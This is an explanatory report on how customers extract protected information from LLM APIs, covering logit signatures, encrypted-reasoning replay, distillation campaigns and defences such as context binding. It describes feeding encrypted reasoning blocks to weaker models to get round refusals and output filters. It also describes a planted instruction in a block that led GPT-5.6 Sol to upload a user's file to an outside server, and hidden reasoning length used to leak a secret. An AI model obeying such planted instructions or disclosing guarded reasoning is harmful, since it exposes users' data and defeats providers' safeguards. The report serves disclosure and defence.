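The last layer forces a model's logits into fixed relationships, which can serve as a signature. In the toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, the logit of d is always twice the logit of a minus the logit of b. For prompt 2, the logit of d is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Logprobs obey the same rule, because subtracting a constant from all three logits changes both sides equally. Someone who sees the logprobs of a, b and d can therefore test whether they could have come from this model, but someone who sees only those of a and b can't.

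A real model's signature likewise can be detected only when the number of visible tokens exceeds the hidden dimension, so a top-20 list from a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 is far too short. An attacker who has recovered these relationships through an API can also forge the signature by inventing logprobs that satisfy them.

The ellipsoid described earlier, on which a model's logits lie, is much harder to forge. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson and colleagues used it to identify which of four open models had produced a set of logprobs. For each model, they undid the last layer's stretching and measured how far the result was from the original sphere. The result was always several orders of magnitude closer for the true source than for the other models, and the test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the one saved just before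 it. One step of output is enough, but the tester needs at least h logprobs and must know the stretching in advance.

A top-20 list could still rule a model out. A shortened list from the right model can fall anywhere inside the ellipsoid's shadow, just as the shadow of a hollow ball is a filled disc. A list that falls outside must come from a different model. Finlayson and colleagues state that this follows from the geometry but do not test it.

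Simpler statistics need far less output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) detected model changes as small as one step of further training by tracking average logprobs at a single output token. The test doesn't use logit bias, so decoupling logprobs from logit bias doesn't affect it.

### Estimating probabilities by repeated sampling

A customer can also estimate a hidden token's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the token appears. If the token has probability p, the count after N requests will be about Np, with a typical error of √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the error by Np gives the relative error r, so the attacker needs about

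N = (1 − p) / (p · r²)

requests. Rare tokens are very expensive to measure this way.

| Probability of the token | Requests for a 10% error | Requests for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 84.4% ("time") | 19 | 1,850 |
| 4.2% ("dream") | 2,300 | 230,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |

A 1% error in a token's probability corresponds to an error of about 0.01 in its logit. Binary search with logit bias reaches that precision in 14 requests, even for the rarest token here. With sampling, each answer counts towards the estimates for every token. But the least likely of 100,000 tokens can't have a probability above 1 in 100,000, so estimating the whole list to within 10% takes at least 10 million requests per prompt, compared with 370,000 for the best logit-bias search. On Llama 2, Morris and colleagues also found that a simpler bias search recovered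 useful logits in fewer requests than sampling.

Raising the temperature makes rare tokens appear more often, but it also magnifies errors in the estimated logits. At temperature 2, "dream" rises from 4.2% to 14.0%, and measuring its probability with a 10% error takes about 610 requests instead of 2,300. The attacker then has to double the measured differences between logits to undo the temperature, which doubles their errors. Restoring the original precision takes four times as many requests, about 2,500, which is no improvement on 2,300. Much rarer tokens can benefit, but the minimum of 10 million requests for the whole list applies at any temperature.

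Sampling would be more dangerous if the API always returned the generated token's true logprob. The attacker would then need to sample a token only once to learn its logprob, which takes about 100,000 requests on average for a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000. OpenAI prevents this for tokens outside the top 20 by returning a placeholder of −9999.0 instead.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. One method searches for inputs that produce the rare output, but this doesn't help an attacker who needs a token's probability after one particular prompt.

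An attacker who wants only to recognise a model needs far fewer samples, because common answers are enough. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, in four languages. In the median case, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time. With about 120 requests, Bruckner could check whether a model was the one its seller claimed, with false-alarm and missed-substitution rates both about 10.6%. Using all 40 combinations of question and language reduced both rates to 7.3%.

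A single answer contains less information. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Guo et al., 2026) reports that FLIPS, an earlier method that asks for a sequence made of two symbols, identified the right one of 237 model set-ups less than 70% of the time from one answer.

### Temperature and top-k as untested substitutes

The researchers who extracted OpenAI's last layer in 2024 suggested that free control over temperature and top-k could also leak logits, but they did not build such an attack. Top-k here is the setting that limits the model's choice to the k most likely tokens. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the software sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the remaining ones so that they add up to 1.

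If an API calculated logprobs after this step, changing k would work much like forbidding a token. In the three-token example, reducing k from 3 to 2 removes "dream" and raises "time" from 84.4% to 88.1%. The ratio is 0.958, so the removed token had a probability of 4.2%. An attacker could lower k by one at a time and learn every probability in order of size, although the logprobs would not show which hidden token had which probability.

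Changing the temperature would reveal even less, because it never reorders the tokens and so the same 20 stay on the list. If the logprobs reflected the temperature, the attacker could see how the hidden tokens' combined probability changed as the temperature rose, and infer whether it was concentrated in a few tokens or spread over many. But the attacker couldn't tell which hidden token had which logit, because swapping the logits of any two would leave every visible number the same.

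A provider can block both routes by calculating logprobs before it applies either setting, as OpenAI does for logit bias. The text would still depend on the settings, and *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a customer can use generated text to find out whether a system uses top-k. That reveals how the provider chooses tokens, which is much less information than the logits would give.

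## Encrypted reasoning that could be moved between conversations and models

In July 2026, customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could read many of the reasoning traces that these companies meant to hide. As with logit bias and logprobs, the leak came from two features that did little harm separately. The APIs gave customers an encrypted copy of a model's reasoning to send back later, and let them choose which conversation and model to send it to. Customers couldn't decrypt the copy themselves, but they could send it to a weaker model from the same provider and get that model to write out the reasoning.

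The providers did not withdraw either feature. They limited where each encrypted block works.

### Why customers hold the blocks

Suppose a developer's program sends a model a bug to fix. The model reasons for 3,000 tokens, concludes that the fault is in one of two files, and requests the first. If the model no longer has that reasoning when the file arrives, it has to work out the problem again to determine what to look for.

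Many APIs are stateless, so the server stores nothing between requests and the customer's program sends the whole conversation each time. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that some customers also choose a mode in which the provider retains none of their data. In these cases the customer has to hold the reasoning until the next request, instead of the provider keeping it on its own servers, and the provider encrypts it so that the customer can't read it.

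The block also has to resist tampering. A customer who could rewrite a model's reasoning could steer its answer, for example by inserting a statement that a forbidden request is acceptable.

### What the encryption guarantees

Providers appear to use authenticated encryption, which hides a text and also detects any change to it. The provider has a secret key, K, and uses it to turn the reasoning trace into a ciphertext, c, that looks random. It mixes in a nonce, a number it uses only once, so that two identical traces produce different ciphertexts. It then calculates a short tag, t, from the ciphertext and from some associated data, a:

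t = MAC(K, c, a)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that nobody can calculate without the key. The associated data is information that the tag protects but the encryption doesn't hide. According to the newsletter ByteByteGo, it can include the model's name, the format version and a number that identifies the key.

When the block comes back, the server calculates the tag again and decrypts the block only if the two tags match. If a customer has changed even one character of c or a, the tags differ and the server returns an error. Green tried many such changes to blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all failed.

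But a matching tag proves only that the provider made the block and nobody has altered it. An exact copy passes the same check in any other conversation unless the associated data identifies the original conversation.

Green found that both companies accepted exact copies of encrypted reasoning blocks out of order, in new sessions and in other accounts. To test whether the model read them, he had it reason about a social security number in one session, then moved the block to a new session in a different account. GPT-5.5 produced the same number there, although he had not asked for it in that session.

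He concluded that each company probably used one key for all its customers. A separate key for each account would have stopped customers from using each other's blocks, but they could still have moved their own blocks between conversations. No provider had published a detailed description of its encryption by July 2026, so his conclusion remains an inference from the API's behaviour.

### Three kinds of portability

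*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reusing encrypted reasoning across sessions, across users and across models. All three have legitimate uses.

| Reuse across | What an honest customer can do | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Shorten a long conversation, edit it or continue it in two directions | Put a trace into an invented conversation |
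| Users | Continue an agent's work that someone else has shared | Read traces in other people's published logs, or plant instructions in them |
| Models | Change to a cheaper model in the middle of a task without losing the reasoning | Pass a well-protected model's trace to a less protected one |

For instance, a developer might have an expensive model plan a large change to a program and a cheaper one carry it out. The cheaper model does better if it can read the reasoning behind the plan. A research group might publish a long agent run so that others can resume it near the end without paying for the earlier steps again.

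Reusing encrypted reasoning across users is risky even for someone with no secrets to lose. In a demonstration by Panfilov and colleagues, a block contained a hidden instruction to back up presentation files to an outside server. They put the block into an unrelated conversation and asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script that adds a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the file. A user who resumes a shared conversation cannot check for such an instruction because the block is encrypted.

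### How a weaker model disclosed a stronger model's reasoning

Providers train their best models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and they add filters that detect it in the output. Cheaper models from the same provider often have weaker protection, yet most could read the same encrypted reasoning blocks. Panfilov and colleagues gave blocks from strong models to the weakest compatible model from the same provider and got it to disclose the contents. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so more readily than GPT-5.6 Luna.

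The server decrypts the block as usual, because a model has to read earlier reasoning to continue from it, so the attacker doesn't need to break the encryption. The attacker never asks the strong model to reveal anything, so that model's training to refuse doesn't prevent the attack. A provider that monitors only requests to its strongest model may not notice the attack either.

In early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested which models could read which blocks.

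| Model that produced the block | Models that could read it |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Only Fable 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | All six Claude models tested, including Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | All three GPT-5.6 models |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini | The model that produced it and all three GPT-5.6 models |
| Six Gemini models, from 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.1 Pro | All six |

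Anthropic had therefore already restricted the combination for Fable 5. A customer could start a task on Opus 4.8 and switch to Fable 5 with the reasoning intact, but could not carry Fable 5's reasoning back to Opus 4.8. An attacker who wanted Fable 5's reasoning would have had to get it from Fable 5 itself. Honest customers lost only one kind of model switching, and the rule blocked the method that worked on Anthropic's other models.

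OpenAI's older models also couldn't read blocks from the GPT-5.6 series. That gave little protection, because the series included Luna, a cheap model that could read everything Sol produced. Restricting blocks to models of the same generation helps only if every model in that generation is hard to exploit.

### How accurate the recovered text was

To check their results, Panfilov and colleagues had each source model solve 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition website. The API reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, because customers pay for them. The researchers recovered each trace, sent the text back to the source model as ordinary input, and compared its token count with the number the API had reported for the original reasoning.

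The median ratio of recovered to original length, measured in tokens, was 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the traces, depending on the provider, were within 5% of the original length. The recovered traces were about five times as long as the summaries the API supplies.

Matching lengths are only indirect evidence of accuracy. They show that the weaker model didn't just summarise the trace or stop halfway, but it could still have replaced some words or invented a passage of about the right length. Only the providers have the originals needed to check. One of the researchers writes in a summary for the security company Snyk that the text can be treated as the original, but the paper says that an exact match can't be guaranteed.

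The researchers also collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had posted publicly on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models, and recovered the text of 315,320 blocks. A language model labelled the private information in that text, which included 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 pieces of personal information. Some of this came from benchmarks with invented users, but 62 of the API keys and 33 of the passwords came from genuine sessions.

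The researchers counted 704 sensitive items of all kinds across the genuine sessions, and 640 of them also appeared in the visible conversation. If the weaker model saw only the encrypted blocks, as in the researchers' main example, it could hardly have guessed so many of them. This supports the accuracy of those items, though not of every sentence around them.

The other 64 items appeared only in the reasoning. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier sessions, and users may have deleted others from the visible text before posting it. Asking an agent to remove secrets from a session could add them to the hidden reasoning, because the model sometimes listed what it had to remove. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but 4.9% of the sessions contained at least one leak, because a session can have many blocks.

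The attack was also cheap. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that recovering 10,000 traces through Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720, or 7 cents per trace, at 12,000 input and 12,000 output tokens each. This excludes the cost of producing the traces, which an attacker who takes blocks from public logs doesn't have to pay.

### Tying a block to its context

The main fix is for the provider to add the customer's account, the conversation, the model and a hash of the earlier messages to the associated data when it creates a block. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one letter produces a different code.

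When the block returns, the server doesn't rely on the customer's description of where it came from. It takes the account from the login and the model from the request, and it calculates the hash from the messages it has just received. Call this current context a′. The server decrypts the block only if

MAC(K, c, a′) = t

Suppose a customer with account 1042 uses a strong model in conversation A and receives a block of encrypted reasoning. The customer first sends the block back in conversation A, as normal, then sends it to a weaker model in a new conversation.

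| | Stored in the tag | Next request in conversation A | Request in conversation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 1042 | 1042 | 1042 |
| Conversation | A | A | B |
| Model | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Earlier messages | Hash of the original messages | Same hash | Different hash |
| Result | | Tags match, so the model receives its reasoning | Tags differ, so the server refuses to decrypt the block |

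The block is identical in both requests. In the second, the weaker model never receives the reasoning and so can't disclose it. The customer can't repair the tag without the provider's key.

Each item in the context stops a different kind of reuse. The account number makes blocks from other people's logs useless. The conversation number stops customers from moving their own blocks to another conversation. Naming the model stops them from switching to a weaker one, even within the original conversation. The hash of the messages stops them from rewriting the earlier conversation to make disclosing the reasoning seem reasonable.

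A provider can use some of these checks without the others. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic makes the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5 available only to the organisation that requested it. This protects people who have published their logs. By itself, it wouldn't stop a company from moving blocks between its own conversations, which is all the company needs to do to copy the model.

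### What stops working

The strictest version breaks all the legitimate uses in the earlier table. A developer who switches to a cheaper model loses the reasoning so far. A program that deletes old messages to keep a long conversation within the model's length limit also loses it, because the hash of the remaining messages no longer matches. Nobody can resume a shared agent run with its reasoning intact.

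Panfilov and colleagues propose a looser version to preserve some of these uses. It ties each block to the account, the session and the block before it. Leaving out two random numbers that they add for security, the associated data for block n + 1 contains

H(account, session, H(block n))

where H is the hash function. The server can then check the order of the blocks without requiring every message to be unchanged. To let customers delete old blocks, the provider would keep one short hash that represents the whole set, and use it to check that the remaining blocks belong together. A customer could also continue the same conversation in two directions, since both branches share the same beginning.

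This version is easier to attack because someone can still send an entire conversation, in order, to a weaker model that accepts its blocks. The attacker needs the complete conversation instead of a single block, but anyone who produced the conversation already has it. This version allows such transfers so that customers can move to a cheaper model, and the provider can't tell whether they switch to save money or to extract the trace. A provider that allows switching has to protect the cheaper model almost as well as the expensive one.

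Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that the server should never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this rule would interfere with ordinary use, because in a stateless API the customer resends earlier blocks with each new request. The server would also have to remember which blocks it had accepted, which the stateless design is supposed to avoid.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes how OpenAI's API handles edited conversations. It drops any reasoning that follows an edited message and continues with the request rather than rejecting it. The customer can still send the old reasoning blocks, but they no longer affect the answer. The only sign that reasoning was dropped may be that the model repeats work or gives a worse answer.

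KultureGeek reports that Anthropic API accounts created since 31 August 2026 can't change certain parts of the earlier context when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Older accounts apparently kept this ability, which would keep existing programs from breaking. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers still had to modify their software.

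### Keeping the reasoning on the server

A provider could also store each trace on its own servers instead of sending blocks to customers. The customer's program would receive a random identifier and send it with the next request. Published logs would then contain identifiers instead of blocks, and the provider could delete a trace at any time.

Panfilov and colleagues write that storing reasoning traces on the server and giving users only an identifier would rule out replay and extraction, but this works only if the server also checks the account, conversation and model each identifier is used with. If the server fetched the trace for any conversation and any model, an attacker could still send the identifier to a weaker model. Storing the traces makes these checks easier because the provider can record the account, conversation and model alongside each one.

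If the provider stored the reasoning on its own servers, it would have to pay for the storage and build a more complicated API. Customers who don't want the provider to keep their data couldn't use this approach. Context binding avoids these problems because the customer still holds the encrypted block and the server only has to calculate a tag.

Alternatively, the provider could delete the reasoning after each turn and give the customer nothing to send back, as several providers already offer to do. This removes the danger of customers moving old blocks, but the model in the earlier example would have to work out the bug again when the file arrived.

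Blocks published before the repair are a separate problem because they contain no information about their original context. The provider can make them unreadable by retiring the old key, but this also prevents honest customers from resuming old sessions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers who can prove that a session is theirs could exchange old blocks for new ones. Retiring the key doesn't protect text that an attacker has already recovered, and an attacker's old lists of logits have no key to retire.

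No form of binding stops the intended model from reading encrypted reasoning, so an attacker can stay in the original conversation and try to get that model to repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden". Binding forces the attacker to target the provider's best-protected model, so the attack's success depends on how well that model resists.

Encryption also doesn't hide the length of a reasoning block. In another experiment, Green gave a model a secret and made the amount of hidden reasoning depend on it. The length of the blocks, and even the time the model took to answer, then revealed the secret one bit at a time, although the model never stated it.

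### From a blog post to a campaign

Green published his findings on 29 May 2026, after reporting them to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the results, and his scripts reached the company too late to change its response. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

Green's findings help explain these responses. He had moved blocks between accounts, but a model told not to reveal something in its reasoning mostly obeyed in the new session too. He described the discovery as minor and thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts, though he couldn't say what harm would result. A few weeks later, Panfilov and colleagues used weaker models to get around such instructions.

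Others were already trying to extract reasoning by then. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the first activity to the first week of July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the campaign started slowly on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern. One method was to take encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to reveal it. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

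At the peak, users averaged about four requests each, so a per-account limit would have caught very little. The total was also small compared with the millions of requests needed to measure a hidden dimension. A successful request here could yield thousands of tokens of reasoning, while a request in the logit attack gave four numbers.

OpenAI has not said how many of the requests succeeded. It attributes the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this. Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was produced by distillation. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, eight days before the campaign's peak, so most of the requests OpenAI counted came too late to help train the released model.

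In September, Anthropic similarly accused Moonshot of saving encrypted reasoning from Claude and getting Claude to turn it back into readable text in new sessions, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also said that over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is about six requests per account per day, no more than an ordinary developer might send.

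Panfilov and colleagues told the providers about their attack before publishing it on 10 August. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the attack then stopped working on all three companies' APIs. According to the Snyk summary, the providers did this largely by tightening their checks on blocks, such as tying a block to its conversation and model. The summary doesn't specify which provider used which check. OpenAI confirmed the attack was real and said it had closed a route for recovering another user's reasoning. It also strengthened the barriers between users, organisations and model families, and began checking answers for leaked reasoning as the model wrote them.

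Later work found other ways to extract reasoning through the API (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*; Luo, Ren and colleagues, *Capable yet Parsimonious*, 2026).

### What the providers' figures measure

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that their newer defences work much better, but they measured different things.

| Provider | What it measured | Before | After |
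|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Success rate of test attacks on reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Success rate of test attacks on reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that real attackers extracted | Not published | 10 to 100 times fewer |

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, compares GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards with GPT-6.2 Astra and its updated ones. Its figures come from an internal test in which automated attackers adapted to the defences. If the rates held for real attacks, 16,000 attempts to extract earlier reasoning would have produced about 8,600 traces from the old model and 32 from the new one.

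The test doesn't show how much of this improvement is due to context binding, because the model and several safeguards changed together. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, OpenAI trained the new model to refuse extraction attempts, added classifiers that check both requests and answers, and tied reasoning to its conversation history. It also prevented older, less protected models from reading the new models' blocks. The results combine attacks by six models.

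Binding can't do much against an attack on the current request's reasoning (the second row of the table), because that attack doesn't need to move a block. Its success rate still fell by a factor of 25, presumably because of the training and the classifiers. The rate for earlier reasoning fell by a factor of 270. Binding may account for part of the difference, but the other safeguards could also work better against that kind of attack. To measure binding's effect, OpenAI would have to test the same model with and without it.

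GPT-6 Astra came out after the August repairs, so the starting point of 54.0% suggests that attackers could still recover a great deal of earlier reasoning after those repairs, perhaps by staying in the same conversation. It probably isn't the success rate of the original attack with a weaker model.

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that attackers on its own platform were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, a reduction of 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Here too, several measures changed at once. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes controls on the movement of reasoning, a two-stage classifier, and account bans and usage limits. Anthropic also began to charge for some blocked requests, so that repeated attempts cost money.

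A count of stolen tokens depends on how many requests attackers send as well as how often those requests succeed. If attackers sent a tenth as many requests with the same success rate, the count would fall by 90% even if the defence had not improved. The count also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic failed to detect.

Some attackers may have switched to another provider. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* repeats a report that Anthropic's restrictions led Chinese companies to target OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. The report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm it.

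## What a competitor can still learn from permitted answers

Context binding and decoupling leave the text that customers pay for unchanged. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug receives the repaired code, a summary of the model's reasoning and a record of its tool use, such as the files it opened and the tests it ran. A competitor can send the same request and train its own model on the reply.

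Imitation can also work despite errors that would spoil an attack on a model's last layer. In distillation, the student (the model that learns) needs only examples that are better than its own output, and they don't have to match anything inside the teacher (the model that supplies them). OpenAI points out that a student can also learn from a teacher's judgments about which answers are better, so a competitor could use an API just to grade its own model's answers.

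Hiding the reasoning hurts a competitor who takes no countermeasures. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine versions of defences that change or withhold a teacher model's output. Paraphrasing the output hardly harmed the student model, but removing the reasoning lowered its score on a mathematics test from 67.8% without any defence to 31.4%.

### Writing the missing reasoning

A competitor can respond by generating a substitute for the reasoning that the API leaves out. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a method for this called trace inversion. It starts with a surrogate, an open model whose reasoning anyone can read. The researchers gave the surrogate 10,000 questions on mathematics, science, programming and logic, and saved its traces and answers. Another model then shortened each trace to a summary in the style of the teacher's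 API.

They then trained an inversion model to work backwards. It receives a question x, a summary b and an answer y, and learns to write the surrogate's trace t. Training minimises

−log p(t | x, b, y)

This number falls as the inversion model gives the true trace a higher probability.

Next, they sent 10,000 different questions to the teacher and collected its answers and summaries. The inversion model wrote a trace for each one. One problem was to find the number k that makes a combination of two vectors parallel to another. The teacher returned a vague summary and a short calculation ending in k = −1/3, which the inversion model expanded into a long derivation with doubts and checks. Finally, they trained the student to produce the invented trace followed by the teacher's real answer.

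In the latest version of the paper, the teacher is OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and the students are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The surrogate is either DeepSeek-R1, which is a strong open model, or a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. MATH500 tests competition mathematics, and JEEBench adds physics and chemistry.

| What the student trained on | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
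|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Teacher's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| Teacher's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Traces inverted with the weak surrogate | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |
| Traces inverted with R1 | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |
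| Traces inverted with R1, no summaries | 71.8% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 16.6% |

Training directly on the visible output made both students worse than before. Training on inverted traces worked far better, but the rows for R1 don't show that anyone stole much from GPT-5.4 mini. R1's own traces, which anyone can read, worked as well or better in three of the four comparisons. R1 also scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so an attacker who has R1 gains little from the closed model.

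The results with the weak surrogate are better evidence. Qwen scored 10 and 12 points higher with inverted traces than with the surrogate's own traces, and most of that improvement must come from the teacher's answers and summaries. The gains over the original Qwen model were only 2 and 3 points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, none of the inverted traces improved either student.

Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as the teacher, which let them compare inverted traces with real ones. Qwen's JEEBench score rose from 28.3% to 43.7% with R1's real traces, and to 36.3% with traces inverted using the weak surrogate. Hiding the traces would have denied the attacker about half the gain.

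Sending 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini cost only $173. With R1 as the surrogate, Qwen's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% after 5,000 questions, which was below its starting point, to 80.8% after 15,000. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says in *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker can collect. Closing accounts can therefore limit distillation even when the answers are unprotected. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

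### Learning from actions

An agent's actions can teach a student even without invented reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on a teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. To preserve the students' own way of reasoning, the researchers also penalised them for drifting from text the students had written before the training. When the researchers turned reasoning back on, the students reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher.

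Kopiczko and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the output of an open teacher model. Training on the teacher's actions alone raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks in simulated apps, from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. They then trained Qwen3-4B on GPT-5.6 Luna's visible output and the reasoning summaries from its API. It reached 48% on AppWorld, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, rose from 3% to 28%.

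These gains are much larger than those from trace inversion. One reason may be that each file an agent opens or command it runs reveals a decision, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem may reveal only the result. A provider can't hide actions that take place on the customer's computer.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Researchers usually test a defence by training a student model on the protected output and immediately measuring the student's score. A company that wants a competitive model would probably then train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that this further training can remove much of a defence's effect.

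Distillation and RL improve a student in different ways. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose distillation raises p, the student's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts then rises from 1.3% to 72%, and RL can reinforce that success. In the tests by Javaheri and colleagues, distillation increased the share of problems a model could solve in many attempts (sometimes called its reasoning boundary) more than RL did, while RL usually improved single-attempt accuracy more. An imperfect trace can therefore be useful if it makes a correct solution possible, even if the student can't produce one reliably.

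They first tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that uses a stand-in student to estimate which tokens would make a model trained on them worse, then has the teacher favour those tokens. Low, mild and high levels of this "poisoning" also reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. The table shows average scores on three mathematics tests, GSM8K, Minerva and MATH500.

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen2.5-0.5B before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B after RL | Llama-3.2-3B before RL | Llama-3.2-3B after RL |
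|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unpoisoned | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low poisoning | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High poisoning | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

For the Qwen student, RL eliminated the effect of low and mild poisoning. But RL without any distillation gave almost the same score, so even unpoisoned traces had added little that the defence could protect. Minerva, which is harder than GSM8K, is more informative because unpoisoned traces added 2.5 points after RL. Students trained on traces with low or mild poisoning kept nearly all of that gain.

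The paper's title is too strong for the Llama student, where the protection grew after RL. Low poisoning lowered this student's score by 1.4 points before RL and 5.6 points afterwards, and it finished below a student that had never seen the teacher's traces. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the poisoned teacher may simply have been a worse teacher. That wouldn't help the attacker, but the defence is still unattractive because every customer would get the less accurate model.

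An attacker can also adapt during distillation. In *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026), student models gave more weight to the examples that taught them most, and recovered substantially more ability than standard tests of the same defences suggested. Against these students, a defence that combines the teacher's predictions with those of a stand-in student looked nearly as good as defences that need much more computation.

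### Summaries compared with exact traces

Providers mostly summarize traces instead of poisoning them. To test this defence, Javaheri and colleagues shortened an open teacher's traces and asked a weak model to expand the summaries into full solutions. The weak model needs no training, unlike the model that writes the traces in trace inversion. They distilled one Llama-3.2-3B student on the exact traces and another on the expanded summaries, applied RL to both, and then repeated the process with harder problems.

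| Stage of training | GSM8K, exact traces | GSM8K, expanded summaries | Harder tests, exact traces | Harder tests, expanded summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distillation | 33.4% | 24.0% | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| First RL | 48.7% | 36.7% | 21.5% | 21.8% |
| Second distillation | 41.2% | 32.3% | 17.0% | 14.1% |
| Second RL | 48.4% | 49.0% | 24.3% | 22.1% |

After one round, the student trained on expanded summaries matched the one trained on exact traces on the harder tests (the average of Minerva and MATH500), and both beat the 16.1% from RL alone. On GSM8K, the student trained on summaries was still 12 points behind the other student and had fallen below the 40.7% from RL alone. A second round closed the GSM8K gap, but a gap of about 2 points opened on the harder tests.

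The summaries contained the useful information. When the weak model wrote solutions without seeing them, distillation gave no benefit after RL. Expanding the summaries was also necessary, since a student trained on the bare summaries was no better after RL than one trained with RL alone.

The researchers repeated the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For comparison, they obtained exact traces from the Claude and GPT models using the replay attack on encrypted reasoning, which still worked through Microsoft's Azure service. After RL, students trained on the exact traces averaged 29.1% and 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for RL alone. Expanded summaries gave similar results.

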